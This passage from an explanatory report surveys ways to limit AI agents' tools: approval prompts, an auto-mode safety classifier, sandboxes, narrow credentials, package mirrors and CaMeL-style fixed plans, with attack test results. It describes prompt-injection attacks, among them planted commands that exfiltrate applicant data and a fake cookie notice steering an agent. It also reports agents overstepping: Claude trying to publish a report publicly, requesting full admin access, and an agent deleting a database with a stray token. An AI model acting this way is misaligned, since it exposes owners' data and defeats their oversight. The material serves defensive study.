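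Microsoft says its checks preserve the assurances customers had when the agent was published, but gives no detection rates. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, five detectors flagged hardly any of the descriptions written to lure an agent, so this kind of check may miss many of them. Fixed lists lock a tool's name, description and parameters, but the server's operator can still change what the tool does. The lists also go out of date. Developers had modified nearly a third of the tools traced for MCPEvol-Bench.

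### Approval by a person or a classifier

An approval request protects the owner only if the person reading it can recognise a mistake. The bookkeeper would probably notice an entry for a million euros, but a duplicate of a routine invoice would look normal. She sees only nine entries, while Claude Code's users see far more requests and approve nearly all of them. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

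Many users also avoid the requests. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. Anthropic counts 5 per cent who allow any command and another 43 per cent who allow an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly the same as allowing any command, since a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can.

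In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that outperformed the paid testers replaces most requests for the user's permission. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes documentation saying that the classifier blocks actions that exceed the task, affect systems it doesn't recognise as trusted, or appear to follow hostile text. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. Rules that let the agent run any code through an interpreter have no effect in this mode.

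After a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the attempt was blocked.

Besides the experiment with paid testers, the evidence for the classifier also comes mostly from Anthropic or from tests it commissioned:

- Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. A model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have had different tasks.
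- Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 per cent at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic had improved it.
- Trajectory Labs, another testing company, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded without it, so this test could hardly show a benefit. For GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, automatic review reduced the rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent.

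Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even 99 per cent detection is a failing grade for such classifiers, because attackers look for whatever gets through. But a classifier that catches most of an agent's ordinary mistakes is still useful, because mistakes don't adapt to it.

Blocking harmless actions is also a problem, and Anthropic says little about how often it happens. At one customer, about 10 per cent of sessions included a block. Anthropic cites this as a sign that the classifier works without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

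### Sandboxes, credentials and packages

A sandbox works whether or not anyone recognises an action as dangerous. The operating system or a network filter blocks access to every file and address the owner has not listed. In the invoice run, a malicious package could read the 40 invoices in the sandbox but could not connect to the accounting service or to an attacker's server.

Sandboxes have two gaps that matter for a searching agent. A sandbox confines code, but most catalogue tools run outside it, so the agent could read an invoice in the sandbox and send it out with an email tool. Data can also leave through a permitted address. npm accepts new packages at the same address it uses for downloads, so malicious code with an attacker's npm account could publish the invoice as a package. A download-only copy of the registry would prevent this.

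Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Search adds to this maintenance. When an agent finds a useful online service that isn't on the sandbox's network allowlist, a person has to decide whether to add it, or the agent has to work without it.

Credentials can limit the tools that run outside the sandbox. The firm could give the agent an accounting credential that only lets it create drafts for one company. The accounting service would enforce this limit for every tool and program that uses the credential, including tools the agent finds later. But the limit works only if the service offers suitable permissions and the owner selects them. At Anthropic, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing but chose a cloud role with full administrative control, which auto mode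 blocked.

Giving credentials a short lifetime limits how long they can be used if they are stolen or forgotten. The agent in the PocketOS accident found its token in an unrelated file. If that token had been set to expire after an hour, it would probably have stopped working before the agent found it. A short lifetime doesn't protect against mistakes made during a task, while the credential is still valid. The deletion in the PocketOS accident took a single call. The evidence for narrow credentials comes mostly from such accidents, which show what a limit would have stopped but not how much useful work it would also have prevented.

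The owner can run a mirror, a private copy of a registry that holds only approved packages, and make it the only package source the sandbox can reach. Like a shortlist in PackMonitor, this keeps out malicious packages with newly registered names. The owner can also fix the exact version of each package and record a checksum, a short value computed from the package file and used to detect any change to it. In the Shai-Hulud and TanStack attacks, malicious code appeared in new versions of genuine packages, so a project that kept to versions approved before the attack would not have installed it.

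Fixed versions also delay security updates, and they don't help if the approved version was already malicious. Approving packages may take little work, at least for established projects. Excluding Go projects, about 2 per cent of the pull requests studied by Twist and Zhang added a dependency. At that rate, a firm whose agents make 1,000 pull requests would have about 20 to review. Agents that try several packages before keeping one would add to that number.

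### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

Another approach prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Willison proposed using two models for this in 2023, and researchers at Google DeepMind developed the idea into CaMeL (capabilities for machine learning) in 2025. It works as follows:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool definitions, but no emails, web pages or other untrusted data. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
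2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables that the privileged model never sees.
3. When the program needs to understand a piece of text, it passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a number or an address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels. *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls these labels capabilities.
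5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the labels and allows or denies the call. The system can also ask the user.

For the invoices, the program might look like this in outline:

```
for file in list_files("invoices"):
    text    = read_pdf(file)
    total   = quarantined_model("find the total", text)
    account = supplier_account(file)     # from the firm's records
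    post_entry(account, total, today)
```

If a supplier's PDF contains an instruction to email the folder to a stranger, the folder isn't sent, because the program has no step that sends email. The PDF can still cause the quarantined model to return a false total. If the program also took the account from the PDF, an attacker could redirect the entry without changing the plan. The labels and policies are meant to stop this kind of attack.

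Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the separation of the two models without any policies. They adapted AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks, so that a coordinating agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents. Each model faced 949 attacks:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
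| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the program must process results that no planning model has seen yet. The researchers therefore had to add each tool's exact output format to its definition. An agent could not use CaMeL with a poorly documented tool that it finds during a task.

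The few attacks that still worked crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for job applicants' details and inserted a summary into its instructions to a notification agent. The database contained a planted command, which the notification agent treated as part of its user's request, and it emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Passing data separately from instructions stopped all the attacks but lowered success on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points.

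Other tests also found major drawbacks to CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own design, which keeps the step-by-step loop, completed 59. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 2.5 per cent of new attacks succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 17.5 per cent without a defence. CaMeL completed 27.5 per cent of the tasks, while a defence called PromptArmor completed 90 per cent and let through 7.5 per cent of the attacks. These percentages would be consistent with a test of only 40 cases, in which the two defences would differ by two successful attacks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

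CaMeL completes even fewer tasks when it checks the labels. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) switched on its policies for AgentDojo's banking tasks, and its success rate halved. They also found that its labels can miss leaks of secret information. Suppose a variable called `rich` starts as true and a program changes it to false only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step and `rich` never receives a secrecy label, although its value now reveals that the balance is high.

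### Why legitimate tasks fail the checks

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, show why label checks block so much ordinary work. Their system fixes the plan and gives every value a level of trust and a level of secrecy. With simple numerical levels, the rule for a value computed from x_1 to x_n is

trust = min(trust(x_1), …, trust(x_n))

secrecy = max(secrecy(x_1), …, secrecy(x_n)).

The system allows a tool call only if its inputs meet the tool's minimum trust level and don't exceed its maximum secrecy level. Suppose the firm's records have a trust level of 2, a supplier's PDF has 0, and `post_entry` requires at least 1. An entry that combines an account from the records with a total from the PDF takes the lower trust level, 0, so the system refuses it. This would stop the attack with a false account number, but it would also prevent the agent from completing the bookkeeper's task.

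In tests on AgentDojo with a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, these checks stopped about 53 per cent of runs. Success on ordinary tasks fell by 24 points, from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. Even without the checks, attacks succeeded in only 0.4 per cent of runs, because the plan was already fixed. Out of 949 attacks, the checks stopped four that would have succeeded. However, the attacks mainly used planted instructions, so they hardly tested the checks' main purpose, stopping false data. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each parameter, which would let the firm demand a trusted account but accept a total from the PDF.

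Their system can also hide the tool definitions from the planner, an idea from *ACE* (2025). The planner invents the tools it needs using only the user's request, and a separate step matches them to installed tools. This keeps misleading descriptions from influencing the plan, but about 75 per cent of runs failed at the matching step. The Apple researchers' plan-then-retrieve method also searched with invented tools, but then let the model plan again with the real definitions. For now, fixed plans work better with a closed catalogue whose definitions the owner trusts.

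### Fixed plans on a computer screen

An agent that operates a computer normally looks at the screen before each click, so a plan fixed in advance needs a branch for everything that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had models write such plans for OSWorld in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps in the OSWorld plans served only as alternatives.

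The researchers report that this approach kept up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the 109 tasks used for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the fixed plan succeeded on 62 within five attempts but only 31 with one. An owner would need a reliable checker to pick out the successful attempts.

False information on the screen can also make an agent with a fixed plan take the wrong branch. Many plans included a step for closing a cookie notice, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as one. The agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site while following its plan exactly. The researchers call this branch steering, and neither of the two extra checks they tried stopped it reliably.

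### Monitoring tools across the economy

The limits described so far apply to one agent or one firm. Stein proposes that governments and regulators also monitor which tools agents can use, because a model's output alone doesn't show what an agent can do. For example, an agent that can only read may give bad advice, but one with a payment tool can move money. Stein also warns that many agents use the same model, so a fault in it could make them all act wrongly at once, for instance by withdrawing money from banks.

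A regulator could use the census of MCP tools to look for tools that take direct action, work in many settings, support high-stakes occupations, spread widely, or were written with AI help. To estimate the stakes, Stein matches tools to occupations in a US database that rates the impact of each occupation's decisions from 0 to 100. Ratings above 75 count as high.

Stein tried the method on tools for financial transactions in a monitoring trial with the UK's financial authorities. The number of servers that could make payments had risen sharply, which would give a regulator reason to check where people install them and what safeguards they have. One trading server had most of its downloads in Cyprus. Public tools can also give early warning of features that AI companies later build in. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built in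 such a tool and eight months before OpenAI did.

This trial shows that a regulator can see a market growing, but it doesn't yet show that monitoring the market prevents harm. Private servers don't appear in the data, and an agent with a general browser tool could pay through a bank's website without any payment tool. Firms can monitor their own agents more closely. Microsoft's Agent 365, for example, lets administrators block tool servers, restrict permissions and trace individual tool calls. Regulators could learn more from records of these calls if they had access to them.

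### Fixed tools, isolation or the model's judgement

Fixed tools make the most sense when an agent does the same job every day. In Partee and colleagues' office tasks, an agent with a fixed list of 100 tools completed almost as many sessions as one that searched. A fixed list also gives the owner something definite to review, as long as it contains no general tool for running code. It would have suited the invoice run poorly, because nobody knew beforehand which PDF library would work.

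For that part of the job, the agent can try any library in a strictly isolated sandbox that holds only copies of the invoices, and the owner doesn't have to predict its choices. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* likewise advises against skipping permission checks outside isolated environments. But the totals eventually have to reach the real accounts, and isolation can't make that step safe. The owner still needs to give the agent a credential with narrow permissions or require approval for that step.

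Relying mainly on the model's judgement interferes least with the agent's work, and it has become more plausible as models improve. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on that test a fixed plan could only have made it less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model resists attacks in general, because these attacks were not adapted to it and large-scale tests have found successful attacks on every leading model. A model can also cause harm without an attacker, as the deleted databases show.

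The right choice also depends on what an error would cost. Suppose a completed task is worth €10 and a fixed plan lowers the success rate by 13.4 percentage points, as it did for the two strongest models. The plan then loses an average of €1.34 per task. If it prevents one harmful outcome in every 10,000 tasks, that outcome would have to cost more than €13,400 for the plan to be worth using. An error by an agent that makes payments could easily cost that much, but an error by one that sorts photographs probably wouldn't.

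A fair comparison would run the same model on the same tasks under each limit, including tasks that need a tool nobody listed. Attackers would know which limit they faced and have many attempts. The results would include the harmless actions blocked and the time people spent on approvals. If leading models still resisted nearly all attacks and rarely caused accidents in everyday use, owners would have good reason to rely on the models' judgement. If attackers kept succeeding, the choice between isolation and fixed tools would depend on how many of the tasks required searching.
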